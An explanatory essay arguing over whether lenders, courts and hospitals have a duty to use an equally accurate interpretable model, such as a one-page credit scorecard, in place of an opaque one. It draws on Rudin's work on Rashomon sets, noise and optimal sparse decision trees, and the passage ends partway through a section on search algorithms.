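# Whether an equally accurate transparent model creates a duty to use it

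## The question and the terms it uses

Banks, employers, landlords, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan, a patient will return to hospital, or police will arrest a released prisoner again. Some of these models are short enough to fit on an index card. Others combine hundreds of quantities in ways that nobody can follow, or belong to companies that keep them secret. On many tasks the readable models predict about as well as the unreadable ones. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether an organisation that could use a readable model may still use an unreadable one on people who have a lot to lose.

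A lender refuses a loan applicant because its model puts her risk of default too high, and nobody at the lender can say how the model got from her application to that figure. The lender could instead have used a scorecard, a one-page form that gives points for things like missed payments and the share of her credit limit already in use, then compares the total with a cut-off. The scorecard predicts default as well as the model does. Did the lender owe it to her to use the scorecard?

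### Prediction models and accuracy

The legal scholar Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin define a predictive model in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) as a formula that takes facts about a new case and returns a prediction. In their example the facts are a prisoner's age, education, criminal history and conduct in prison, and the prediction is a 14 per cent chance of re-arrest within two years of release. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, usually chooses which facts the formula uses and how to combine them, based on records of past cases with known outcomes (the training data).

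An algorithm is different from the model it produces, and a very complicated algorithm can produce a very simple model. Garrett and Rudin give an example of such a model that can be stated in one sentence. It predicts re-arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes, and it predicts no re-arrest for everyone else.

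A model can score well on its training data by fitting patterns that occur there only by chance. Evaluators therefore measure accuracy, the share of cases a model predicts correctly, on test data, which are separate records the algorithm never used. Suppose the lender has records of 50,000 finished loans, half of which ended in default. It trains both models on 40,000 of them and tests both on the other 10,000, keeping the even split in each set. Random guessing would get about 5,000 of the test loans right. The opaque model gets 7,300 right (73.0 per cent) and the scorecard gets 7,280 right (72.8 per cent).

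Whether accuracies of 73.0% and 72.8% count as equal depends on the tolerance, which is the largest loss of accuracy that a judge will treat as no loss. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call two models equivalent when their scores on a test set differ by no more than a threshold suited to the context. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, or 50 loans in 10,000, the lender's scorecard counts as equal to its opaque model.

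Two equally accurate models can treat the same person differently, as Black and colleagues stress. The lender's two models make 2,700 and 2,720 errors. They disagree about only 20 loans if their errors overlap as much as possible, and about 5,420 if their errors do not overlap at all. So the applicant might or might not have got her loan under the scorecard, but her complaint about the opaque model does not depend on whether she would have.

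### Two kinds of opacity

Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of "black box" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. Some models are too complicated for any human to comprehend, some are proprietary and their owners will not show them, and some are both.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, appears to be secret but not complicated. It takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company disclosed it. Outsiders studying a public model at least know which variables it uses and what form the calculation takes, even if it is complicated, but they may have no way to run a secret model, even a simple one. An owner who wants to keep a formula secret also has a reason to make it longer, because a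 competitor can easily reconstruct a very short one from its outputs.

Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies, because publishing a model's formula ends the secrecy but doesn't make the formula simpler. Garrett and Rudin call a model "transparent" when its owner shares the formula and "interpretable" when people can understand it, so a published but confusing formula is still transparent in their sense. The refused applicant needs a model that is both. In the fuller sense that matters to her, a model is transparent if a suitably trained person can follow its own calculation from input to output.

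"Suitably trained" addresses another obstacle, the reader's lack of technical literacy. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) lists this as one of three sources of opacity, following the scholar Burrell. The other two are deliberate concealment and the mismatch between machine calculation and human reasoning. A scorecard may puzzle an applicant who has never seen one, but a loan officer or debt adviser can explain it to her, which nobody can do with a model that even experts don't understand.

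The class of transparent models has no sharp boundary. *No silver bullet* objects that the term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and is unlikely to get a widely accepted one. Rudin agrees that no single definition will work and says the meaning depends on the field. For data in tables, such as credit records, she considers a small number of variables a useful measure of interpretability, since people can handle only about seven items at once. Other fields may use different constraints, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall when a particular variable rises. She describes interpretability as a spectrum, and a scorecard with sixty lines would fall somewhere in the middle. This vagueness matters for any rule that depends on the term, but it does not affect clear cases such as the lender's one-page form.

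### Explanations made afterwards

A lender with an opaque model can still give applicants reasons. These usually come from a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of the model's output produced afterwards, often by fitting a second, simpler model to the first one's predictions. Rudin's objection starts from the point that if the second model always matched the first, the lender could use the second alone. Since the lender keeps both, they must differ somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of people is wrong for the other 10 per cent.

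An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be false. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and it would then give a false account of why a prisoner got a high score. Similarly, a lender might tell an applicant that she was refused a loan because of her debts when the model had reacted to her recent requests for credit, which tend to rise along with debts. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes such accounts as "how-possibly" explanations, because they give one way the model might work, which need not be the way it does. A scorecard needs no second model to explain it, because the points on the form are the whole calculation.

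### Rudin's two proposals

The stronger of two rules that Rudin puts forward for consideration would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". Organisations that make and sell opaque models would become accountable wherever an equally accurate transparent one exists, and Rudin suggests that selling the opaque one could then count as a form of false advertising. She expects the rule to prevent the sale of opaque models that predict re-arrest, and possibly of opaque credit scores. Companies could no longer rely on licence fees for a secret formula, so she proposes paying the developer of a transparent model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

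Rudin warns that the mandate, if applied too broadly, could reduce companies' participation in areas where machine learning might benefit society. Her weaker proposal would allow opaque models but require any organisation that introduces one to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation would have to try those methods, and others could judge whether the claimed gain in accuracy is worth the loss of legibility. She thinks this might achieve much the same effect as the mandate.

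The stronger rule covers only some decisions, and it allows an opaque model when that model is more accurate than the transparent one. It doesn't imply that the transparent model is good enough to use, since both may be poor. The rule is strict, though, in that it applies if an equally accurate transparent model exists and makes no exception for one that would be hard to find.

Rudin's later work shifts from a ban to a presumption in favor of interpretable models. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) want these models used "by default" for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions where a model is never wrong, nobody needs a reason for its output, or building an interpretable one is impractical. Garrett and Rudin argue for a similar presumption in criminal cases, where the government would have to justify any opaque model. A presumption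 requires more of the user than the 2019 mandate because it applies before anyone has produced an equally accurate alternative.

### The argument in steps

The case for the scorecard has five premises.

1. A transparent model exists that predicts as accurately as the opaque one, within the tolerance.
2. The organisation can find it at reasonable cost.
3. The opacity of the other model burdens someone.
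4. No other reason favours the opaque model.
5. A burden that serves no purpose is unjustified.

If all five hold, the organisation is not justified in using the opaque model on the people it burdens. The first four concern a particular deployment, so the argument can succeed against one lender but fail against another lender or a hospital.

Credit scoring provides a well-known example of premise 1. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues submitted a readable model instead, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on those data. She generally expects such results because noisy data usually allow a large set of near-best models, called the Rashomon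 set, and a large set probably contains some simple ones. This expectation sometimes fails. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and the best readable one 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) The argument applies to that case only if a judge is willing to treat the gap as no loss.

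The wording of Rudin's mandate omits premise 2. Without that premise, the lender would be at fault for not using a formula that nobody has discovered yet. Rudin grants that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge to build, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

On premise 3, *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions to one another, which breaks down when an applicant receives only a notice of rejection. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity harms people by making it harder to decide what to do next. People shape their lives by learning what causes what, and an applicant who cannot find out what caused the refusal does not know whether to pay down a card, wait a year or look for a better-paid job. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023)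 sets out the opposing view for medicine, that opacity is acceptable once a treatment's reliability and benefit are established, just as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they do not know. That comparison is a good argument against forbidding opaque models altogether. It is weaker when an equally accurate transparent model is available, since a doctor choosing between two equally effective drugs would have some reason to prefer the one whose mechanism is understood.

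Premise 4 has to address trade secrets, the fear that applicants will game a published formula, and the cost of switching. It does not have to address superior accuracy, because premise 1 has already excluded it. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. One can accept both this principle and the five premises. Where the opaque model gives better outcomes, the five-premise argument does not apply, and where outcomes are equal, Watson's principle does not choose between the models.

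Premise 5 is so undemanding that someone who cares only about total welfare can accept it, and so can someone who thinks each person has a claim against pointless burdens. But premise 4 then has to be very strong, because any genuine reason for using the opaque model, however slight, gives the burden a purpose. A defender of the duty will probably have to weaken premise 4 to the claim that the remaining reasons do not *outweigh* the burden, and then say how heavy the burden is.

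### Duties to search, to report and to use

The argument could support any of three duties. A duty to search would require the lender to look for an equally accurate transparent model before deploying an opaque one. A duty to report would require it to publish how the best transparent model it found compares, and a duty to use would require it to deploy that model if the two are equally accurate. Rudin's stronger proposal is a duty to use, and her weaker one is a duty to report, which also requires a search. The duties work poorly on their own. A lender that only had to use an equally accurate transparent model it knew of would have an incentive not to look for one, and a lender that only had to search could find the scorecard and not use it.

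The five premises lead to a moral duty. A legal duty needs a statute, a regulation or a court ruling, and lawmakers have to consider matters that the premises leave out, such as who must prove that the models are equally accurate and what happens when a regulator makes a mistake. Rudin's caveat about driving companies away is one such matter, and it counts against a broad mandate even if every use of an unnecessary opaque model is wrong.

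US law already contains two tests that compare a practice with its alternatives. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if no one intended to discriminate. A business that has justified its practice can still lose if there is a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the same need with less disparate impact. Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for such alternatives among equally accurate models and use them. This argument supports using a scorecard only if the scorecard also reduces the disparity, and a legible model does not necessarily do so.

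The doctrine's reach is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from the federal credit regulation effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association challenged the change in court that October. The change does not alter the applicant's moral complaint.

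The other test, for unfair practices, does not require harm to a protected group. In its policy statement on unfairness, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an injury to consumers as unfair when it is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it. A lender defending its opaque model on the last point would have to name a benefit that the scorecard does not also provide.

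## Why an equally accurate transparent model often exists

The lender in the example had a scorecard as accurate as its opaque model. Another lender's records might not allow one, in which case the argument fails at premise 1. There is reason to expect a match, though, because most data sets allow a great many models of nearly equal accuracy. Under certain conditions some of those models must be simple, and researchers have checked whether simple ones exist for credit, criminal and medical records.

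### Breiman's observation

Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses only five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Breiman pointed out that many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. He gives three equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

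He found the same thing with other kinds of model. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction, and removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident.

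Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, in which 50 or 100 trees vote on each case, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In his tests, a forest cut the error rate in recognising letters of the alphabet from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent. On records of diabetes patients, it cut the rate only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent. A plausible reason is that a letter's shape determines which letter it is, whereas a few medical measurements leave a diagnosis uncertain.

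Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman compared the forests with the wrong trees. His single trees came from CART, an algorithm he and three colleagues published in 1984. CART builds trees using rules of thumb rather than a search for the best tree overall, which 1984 computers could not have found anyway. A good tree may therefore exist even when CART fails to find one. Rudin makes a similar point about linear models, which Breiman also used as examples of simplicity. A linear model changes predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, can follow that shape and still fit on a sheet of paper.

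### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

The formal definition needs four ingredients. F is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels. L(f) is the error of a model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error exceeds the lowest by no more than the tolerance:

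R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, usually measure L on the training data. They also define a "true" Rashomon set, based on error in the whole population. Nobody can compute this set, but test data can be used to estimate it. Suppose the lender's opaque model, with a test error of 27.0 per cent, is the best in a class that also includes scorecards. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the Rashomon set then includes every model in the class with an error of up to 27.5 per cent, including the scorecard, at 27.2 per cent.

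The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. For a finite class, this is the fraction of models that are nearly as good as the best. The 2019 study estimated this fraction for seven-level decision trees on 38 public data sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Even the ratios classed as large were only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so an analyst who picked trees at random would almost certainly never find a good one. But the class is so large that even a tiny fraction of it can be a great many models. A full seven-level tree has 127 splits, so with 20 yes-or-no variables there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ ways to choose the variables, though many give identical predictions.

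### From many good models to a simple one

A large Rashomon set need not contain any simple model. For example, changing the sixth decimal place of one coefficient in an opaque formula with hundreds of terms gives a new formula that is about as accurate. An analyst could produce millions of formulas this way without producing one that a person could understand.

Semenova and colleagues therefore add the condition that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. Their argument uses a class of complex models, a class of simple models within it, and a measure of the distance between two models. For the lender, a convenient measure is the share of applicants for whom the two models give different predictions.

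1. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set of the complex class lies within a distance δ of some simple model.
2. Assume also that a small change in a model makes only a small change in its error. The lender's distance meets this condition, because two models that disagree about 1 per cent of applicants can differ in error by at most one percentage point.
3. Around any model, draw a "ball" containing all the models within δ of it. Fit as many non-overlapping balls as possible inside the Rashomon set. Their centres must be more than 2δ apart, and mathematicians call the largest possible number of them the 2δ-packing number.
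4. By the first assumption, each ball contains at least one simple model. That model is nearly as good as the best, because the ball lies inside the Rashomon set. Since the balls do not overlap, each one contributes a different simple model.

The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as its packing number. The second assumption allows balls to fit inside the set. In the lender's case, a ball centered on the opaque model with a radius of half a percentage point fits inside the set, so any scorecard that disagrees with that model on at most 50 loans in 10,000 is within the tolerance.

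Without the first assumption, the simple models might all lie in a part of the complex class where no model predicts well, however many good models there are elsewhere. Without the second, simple models could be spread throughout the class and still miss the good ones, because error might jump sharply between neighbouring models. The 2019 paper shows how the number of good models matters with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for the paper's accuracy guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability, and the number rises to 5,156 if only 0.1 per cent are good.

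Rudin and colleagues think it is generally reasonable to assume that a complex model always has a simple one close to it. Shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and a set of boosted trees, each added to correct the errors of those before it, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But a class of models that is certain to contain a close match may contain only models that are far too long to read. One approximation result that Semenova and colleagues cite concerns models that divide people into groups and give everyone in a group the same prediction. Halving the guaranteed distance from a smooth complex model takes twice as many groups with one variable, but 1,024 times as many with ten.

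Also, "simple" in the theorem means only that a model comes from a smaller class, and a loan officer may still be unable to follow it. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data and algorithms. The packing argument is thus a good explanation of why simple models often do well, but a particular lender cannot conclude from it that an equally accurate one-page scorecard exists for its records.

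### Why noise favours simple models

Two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them later loses her job. Statisticians call this unpredictability noise, and Breiman describes it as the effect of variables that nobody measured. Noise allows many different models to be almost equally accurate. Suppose the lender's records give some applicants a 55 per cent chance of default. Predicting default for them will be wrong 45 per cent of the time, and predicting repayment will be wrong 55 per cent of the time. If one model predicts default for these applicants, a second could predict repayment for 500 of them in a pool of 10,000 applicants and make only 50 more errors on average, which is the most the lender will accept. If their chance of default were 95 per cent, the second model could reverse only 55 predictions within that limit.

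*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps that lead from noisy outcomes to simple models.

1. **Noise makes a model's errors more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of cases, and then 20 per cent of the outcomes flip at random. Its error rate rises to 26 per cent, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The paper proves that random flipping always has this effect, and extends the result to some less uniform kinds of noise.
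2. **Variable errors make training results a worse guide to future performance.** The paper derives an upper limit on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error. The limit rises with the variance and falls as the number of records grows.
3. **The analyst notices and simplifies.** Cross-validation, in which analysts repeatedly hold back part of the training data to test on, reveals the gap. On four real data sets, the tree depth that cross-validation selected fell as the researchers added noise.
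4. **A simpler class contains a larger fraction of good models.** Adding a level to a decision tree creates bad trees faster than good ones. The researchers prove this under some assumptions about the variables and the trees, and they found the same pattern in 19 data sets. The packing argument then suggests that an even simpler class may also contain a good model.

They also tested the link between noise and the Rashomon set directly. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes at random and listed all the good four-level trees each time. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. They then derived an upper limit on how much good models can disagree. If the best model has a 27 per cent error rate and the tolerance is half a percentage point, two good models can disagree about up to 41 per cent of people on average. If the best model's error rate is 2 per cent,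 the limit is about 6 per cent.

According to the paper, the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets still rests mostly on experiments. The third step also depends on what analysts do, and the paper criticizes many of them for continuing to use complicated models on noisy data.

The argument can weaken when a lender has more records or measures more about its applicants. In the second step, quadrupling the number of records cuts the part of the limit that depends on variance by about half. A lender with millions of past loans can therefore fit fine detail that a lender with 10,000 could not distinguish from noise, and a complex model may then be more accurate. The amount of noise also depends on what the lender measures. If it begins to collect applicants' bank transactions, some defaults that looked random may become predictable, possibly through patterns that no scorecard captures.

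### Comparisons on credit and re-arrest data

The best-known credit comparison uses data FICO released for its 2018 competition, which describe borrowers' credit histories with 23 variables. Rudin and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on these data and tested each on ten separate portions. The two-layer additive model, the readable one from the competition, scores related groups of variables, such as those on missed payments, and then combines the group scores. A model with a higher AUC ranks borrowers by risk more reliably.

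| Model | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 ± 0.017 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 0.720 ± 0.029 | 0.795 ± 0.027 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 ± 0.022 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 ± 0.024 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine (curved) | 0.727 ± 0.023 | 0.799 ± 0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 ± 0.023 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
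| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 ± 0.020 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |

The additive model came first on both measures. Its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than that of boosted trees, but this lead is smaller than the spread of either result, so there is little reason to call it better. Still, the table gives good reason to doubt that the opaque models have any meaningful advantage. Smaller models did about as well. A decision tree with only seven end points reached an accuracy of about 72 per cent, and an additive model with 11 variables reached 72.3 per cent.

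These models also differ from one another, as Breiman would have expected. Scrambling the values of one variable, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 per cent and the two-layer model's by only 1 per cent.

The borrowers in these data seem to come from an unusually risky group, about half of whom defaulted. Rudin and colleagues treat this as a sign that readable models should do at least as well on easier problems. Their own theory suggests some caution, because noise is high in a group whose members are all hard to tell apart, and high noise favours simple models. A lender that assesses the general public might find a larger accuracy gap between readable and complex models.

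The three-rule model of re-arrest that Garrett and Rudin state in one sentence came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. Rudin reports that this model is as accurate as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. The comparison uses records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. CORELS had a small advantage because it learned from the outcomes in these records, while COMPAS had scored the same people before anyone knew the outcomes. But Rudin also cites studies that trained readable and opaque models on the same data, across many types of crime and definitions of re-offending, and found the two kinds of model about equally accurate.

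These comparisons all take the data as fixed, which may understate what readable models can do. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables to estimate a probability. The power company's engineers could read the logistic models, so they spotted errors in the data and suggested better variables, and the corrected models were more accurate. This is one team's experience, and a different team might have found the same errors another way.

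### Where the argument fails

If a complicated function determines every outcome exactly, with no noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small, because any simplification produces errors that noise can't mask. Rudin and colleagues say this is why post-hoc explanations tend to be inaccurate. An analyst who fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs is trying to copy a complicated, noise-free function, which is much harder than predicting the real, noisy outcomes. So a lender that shows no scorecard can reproduce its opaque model's decisions has not ruled out a scorecard that predicts default equally well.

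Simple models can sometimes work even when the data lacks noise. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, because the digits look clearly different. The difficult problems are those where the outcome is certain but depends on the variables in a complicated way.

Even where a simple model exists, an analyst may fail to find it. Finding the best model of a readable form is often NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Semenova's *In Pursuit of Simplicity* (2024) says only that a large Rashomon set "perhaps" contains the simple model an analyst wants, and offers the theory as a way to judge whether a search is worth starting. Modern algorithms can complete many such searches in minutes, but the packing argument itself doesn't show how to find the model it proves to exist.

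The tolerance in the research may also be looser than a judge would accept. In the 2019 study of 38 data sets, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, performed within about five percentage points of each other wherever the Rashomon ratio was large. Five points is ten times the lender's tolerance, or 500 loans in 10,000. The algorithms also sometimes performed similarly on data sets where the ratio was small, so similar performance does not show that the ratio is large.

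### Recent evidence for and against

In a 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin restates the optimistic view that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most noisy tabular data, where neural networks have made little difference despite their success with images and language. Rudin and colleagues add that standard algorithms so seldom differ on tabular data that researchers had to assemble collections of "hard" data sets to tell them apart. A benchmark built that way will show larger gaps than a typical lender would meet, and a benchmark of easy data sets will show smaller ones, so neither can replace a comparison on the lender's own records.

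An October 2026 study of kidney transplants, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, suggests the opposite. Under US transplant rules, organisations offer each donated kidney to compatible patients in order of priority. Nearly 30 per cent of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, largely because they are hard to place in that order and deteriorate while the offers continue. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues predicted whether any of the first 100 patients on the list would accept a given kidney, so that organisations could offer the hard-to-place ones elsewhere sooner. They trained their models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574.

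XGBoost, a widely used system for building boosted trees, got 81.5 per cent of the test kidneys right. A random forest got 80.1 per cent, a single CART tree 78.8 per cent and logistic regression 75.8 per cent. The researchers then built the Arbitrator, which combines the CART tree with 80 rules taken from the random forest. It makes a recommendation only when the evidence behind the tree or the rules is clear and the two do not conflict. It handled 93.5 per cent of cases this way and passed the rest to XGBoost. Overall accuracy was 80.2 per cent.

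The Arbitrator's shortfall was very uneven. For the 79 per cent of kidneys where the tree and the rules clearly agreed, it was right 84.9 per cent of the time and XGBoost 85.3 per cent, a difference within the lender's tolerance. About two-thirds of the extra loss from its mistakes came from the 14 per cent of kidneys where only the tree or only the rules gave a clear answer. Among 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that had gone to waste, XGBoost picked out 2,079 as candidates for faster placement and the Arbitrator 1,920, a difference of 159 kidneys that few judges would dismiss.

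The readable models that Pollack and colleagues tried did predict less well, and they say it is well known that interpretability reduces predictive power somewhat. But a better readable model may be possible. They built their single tree with CART, the algorithm that Rudin says misses good trees. Their logistic regression used five variables, while XGBoost could use a set they built from 188 inputs. They did not test additive models or trees from modern optimising algorithms.

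Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that noise alone makes simple models competitive. Whether someone accepts a kidney is a noisy outcome, since even XGBoost got nearly one case in five wrong, yet XGBoost beat every simpler model. The size of the data set may be part of the reason, because a complex model trained on 100,000 records can learn real interactions between medical variables that a smaller data set would not reveal.

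A newer type of opaque model could be more accurate than transparent models on small data sets too. Developers train a tabular foundation model in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial, so that it can make predictions for a new table without being built from scratch. The best known is TabPFN, whose developers reported in 2025 that it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The four-step argument assumes that an analyst learns only from the records at hand, but a model with prior training also uses patterns from other tables, so a shortage of records limits it less. It still can't predict the part of an outcome that is random given the applicant's variables. The FICO comparison did not include such a model, and a lender relying on that comparison today would have to add one.

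### Which data support the premise

The evidence that a transparent model can be as accurate as an opaque one is strongest where each variable means something to a person, the outcome depends heavily on later events, and there are thousands of records. Loan default and re-arrest fit this description, and Rudin and colleagues cite similar results for hospital readmission and death. In these fields, an organisation that claims its opaque model is more accurate should have to demonstrate the difference in accuracy.

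An equally accurate transparent model is less certain to exist for large data sets with many interacting variables, such as the kidney records, so nobody should assume there is one before trying modern methods. Such models are rare for photographs, recordings and free text, where single pixels or words mean little by themselves.

In all of these cases, whether two models count as equally accurate depends on how large a gap is tolerated. Most published comparisons can rule out a gap of several percentage points, but few can rule out a gap of half a point, the most the lender allows. On the FICO data, for example, accuracy varied by about two points from one test portion to another.

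## How to search for a transparent model, and when to stop

Premise 2 of the argument is that the organisation can find an equally accurate transparent model at reasonable cost. For a lender with a table of credit records, the computing can now take seconds or minutes if the lender uses recent software and sets it to look for short models. The case is harder when a lender has searched and found no such model, because it then has to show that it searched hard enough.

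### The order of the search

Rudin and colleagues recommend an order of work for noisy data in tables. For the lender it comes to five steps.

1. Train several opaque models and record the best accuracy, which is 73.0 per cent in the example. Without this baseline, the lender can't tell whether a scorecard with 70 per cent accuracy is a poor scorecard or about as good as the data allow.
2. Choose a form that the intended reader can use. A loan officer can add up points by hand or follow the questions in a short decision tree. An additive model, with its curve for each variable, needs a chart, which may suit a risk department better than a branch.
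3. Fit that form with a modern optimiser. Rudin and colleagues suggest starting with an additive model, because trees are much harder to optimise. If the simplest forms fall short, the lender can let pairs of variables act together, or build a two-layer model like the one from the FICO competition.
4. Read the result and look for mistakes. For example, an error in the records might lead to a scorecard that treats missed payments as a good sign.
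5. Look through other models of the same form that are about as accurate, and pick one without the mistake.

According to Rudin and colleagues, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model because they can see what is wrong with it. With older software, they had to reformulate the problem and rerun the program for every correction. Some newer programs list all the good models of a given form, so the lender can discard those that reward missed payments and choose among the rest. TimberTrek displays such lists of decision trees, and GAM Changer lets an expert adjust an additive model's curves directly.

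### What an extra rule must earn

Without some limit on size, a decision tree could grow a separate end point for almost every past borrower. Tree optimisers therefore minimise a score that includes a charge for size:

error + λ × size

Error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, size is its number of end points (leaves), and λ (lambda) is the penalty per leaf, which the analyst sets. Each added question splits one leaf into two, so it increases the size by one. At λ = 0.01, an added question lowers the score only if it cuts error by more than one percentage point, or more than 400 of the 40,000 loans in the lender's training data.

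Suppose a tree with 7 leaves misclassifies 27.5 per cent of the training loans, and a tree with 12 leaves misclassifies 26.0 per cent. At λ = 0.01 they score 0.345 and 0.380, so the optimiser selects the smaller tree. At λ = 0.001 they score 0.282 and 0.272, so it selects the larger one.

The lender's tolerance is only half a percentage point, so a penalty of one point per leaf is too high. The optimiser would leave out a rule that raised accuracy by 0.9 of a point, and the resulting tree could fall short of the opaque model when a slightly longer tree would have matched it. A lender that hoped not to find an equally accurate transparent model could make this more likely by setting λ high. For the search to be credible, the lender should try several values of λ and report the most accurate model at each length.

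### What the programs return

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) introduced GOSDT, an algorithm that returns a single tree and a proof that no other tree in the class has a lower score. To prove this without building every tree, GOSDT calculates, for each possible first question, a score that no tree starting with that question can beat. If every tree whose first question is about missed payments must score at least 0.33, and GOSDT has already found a tree that scores 0.32, it can discard the whole group, which may contain millions of trees. It repeats this for later questions until no remaining tree could beat the best one it has found.

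GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find the seven-leaf tree for the FICO credit data. FastSparse, which returns an additive model with few variables, took 3.15 seconds to find the 11-variable model. FasterRisk returns a collection of accurate scorecards like the lender's. TreeFARMS returns every tree whose score is close enough to the best, and on the COMPAS re-arrest data one such list contained 1,365 trees. Rudin and colleagues say FasterRisk and TreeFARMS need only minutes for most reasonably sized problems.

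Many courses and studies still use the 1984 algorithm CART. It chooses the question that best separates the cases, repeats this in each branch, and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. This method can fail badly when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose borrowers default if they have recently changed either their job or their address, but not if they have changed both or neither. Suppose also that half have changed jobs, half have changed address, and the two changes are independent. Neither fact alone predicts default, so CART has no basis for choosing either question, although a tree that used both would classify every borrower correctly.

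Real data are seldom so extreme. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which trees built CART's way were on average one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal trees, and up to ten points less accurate on some data sets. Even the average gap is two to four times the lender's tolerance, so a lender that tried only CART could honestly but wrongly report that no tree is accurate enough.

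CART's trees can also be needlessly long. On a standard test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves beside a GOSDT tree with 9. Re-running CART on many different subsets of the data does not help much. In experiments that Rudin and colleagues cite, it still rarely produced a tree in the Rashomon set.

The lender can use its opaque baseline to help find a transparent replacement. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a version of GOSDT that uses a set of boosted trees to guide its search, for instance by considering only the cut-offs that those trees use. In the paper's tests on the COMPAS and FICO data, this version had similar accuracy on test data to a commercial program for optimal trees, and generally reached it sooner.

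### Faster searches in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best programs could find an optimal decision tree within about 10 minutes for data with thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no variables. Larger problems could take far longer, because each extra level multiplies the number of possible trees.

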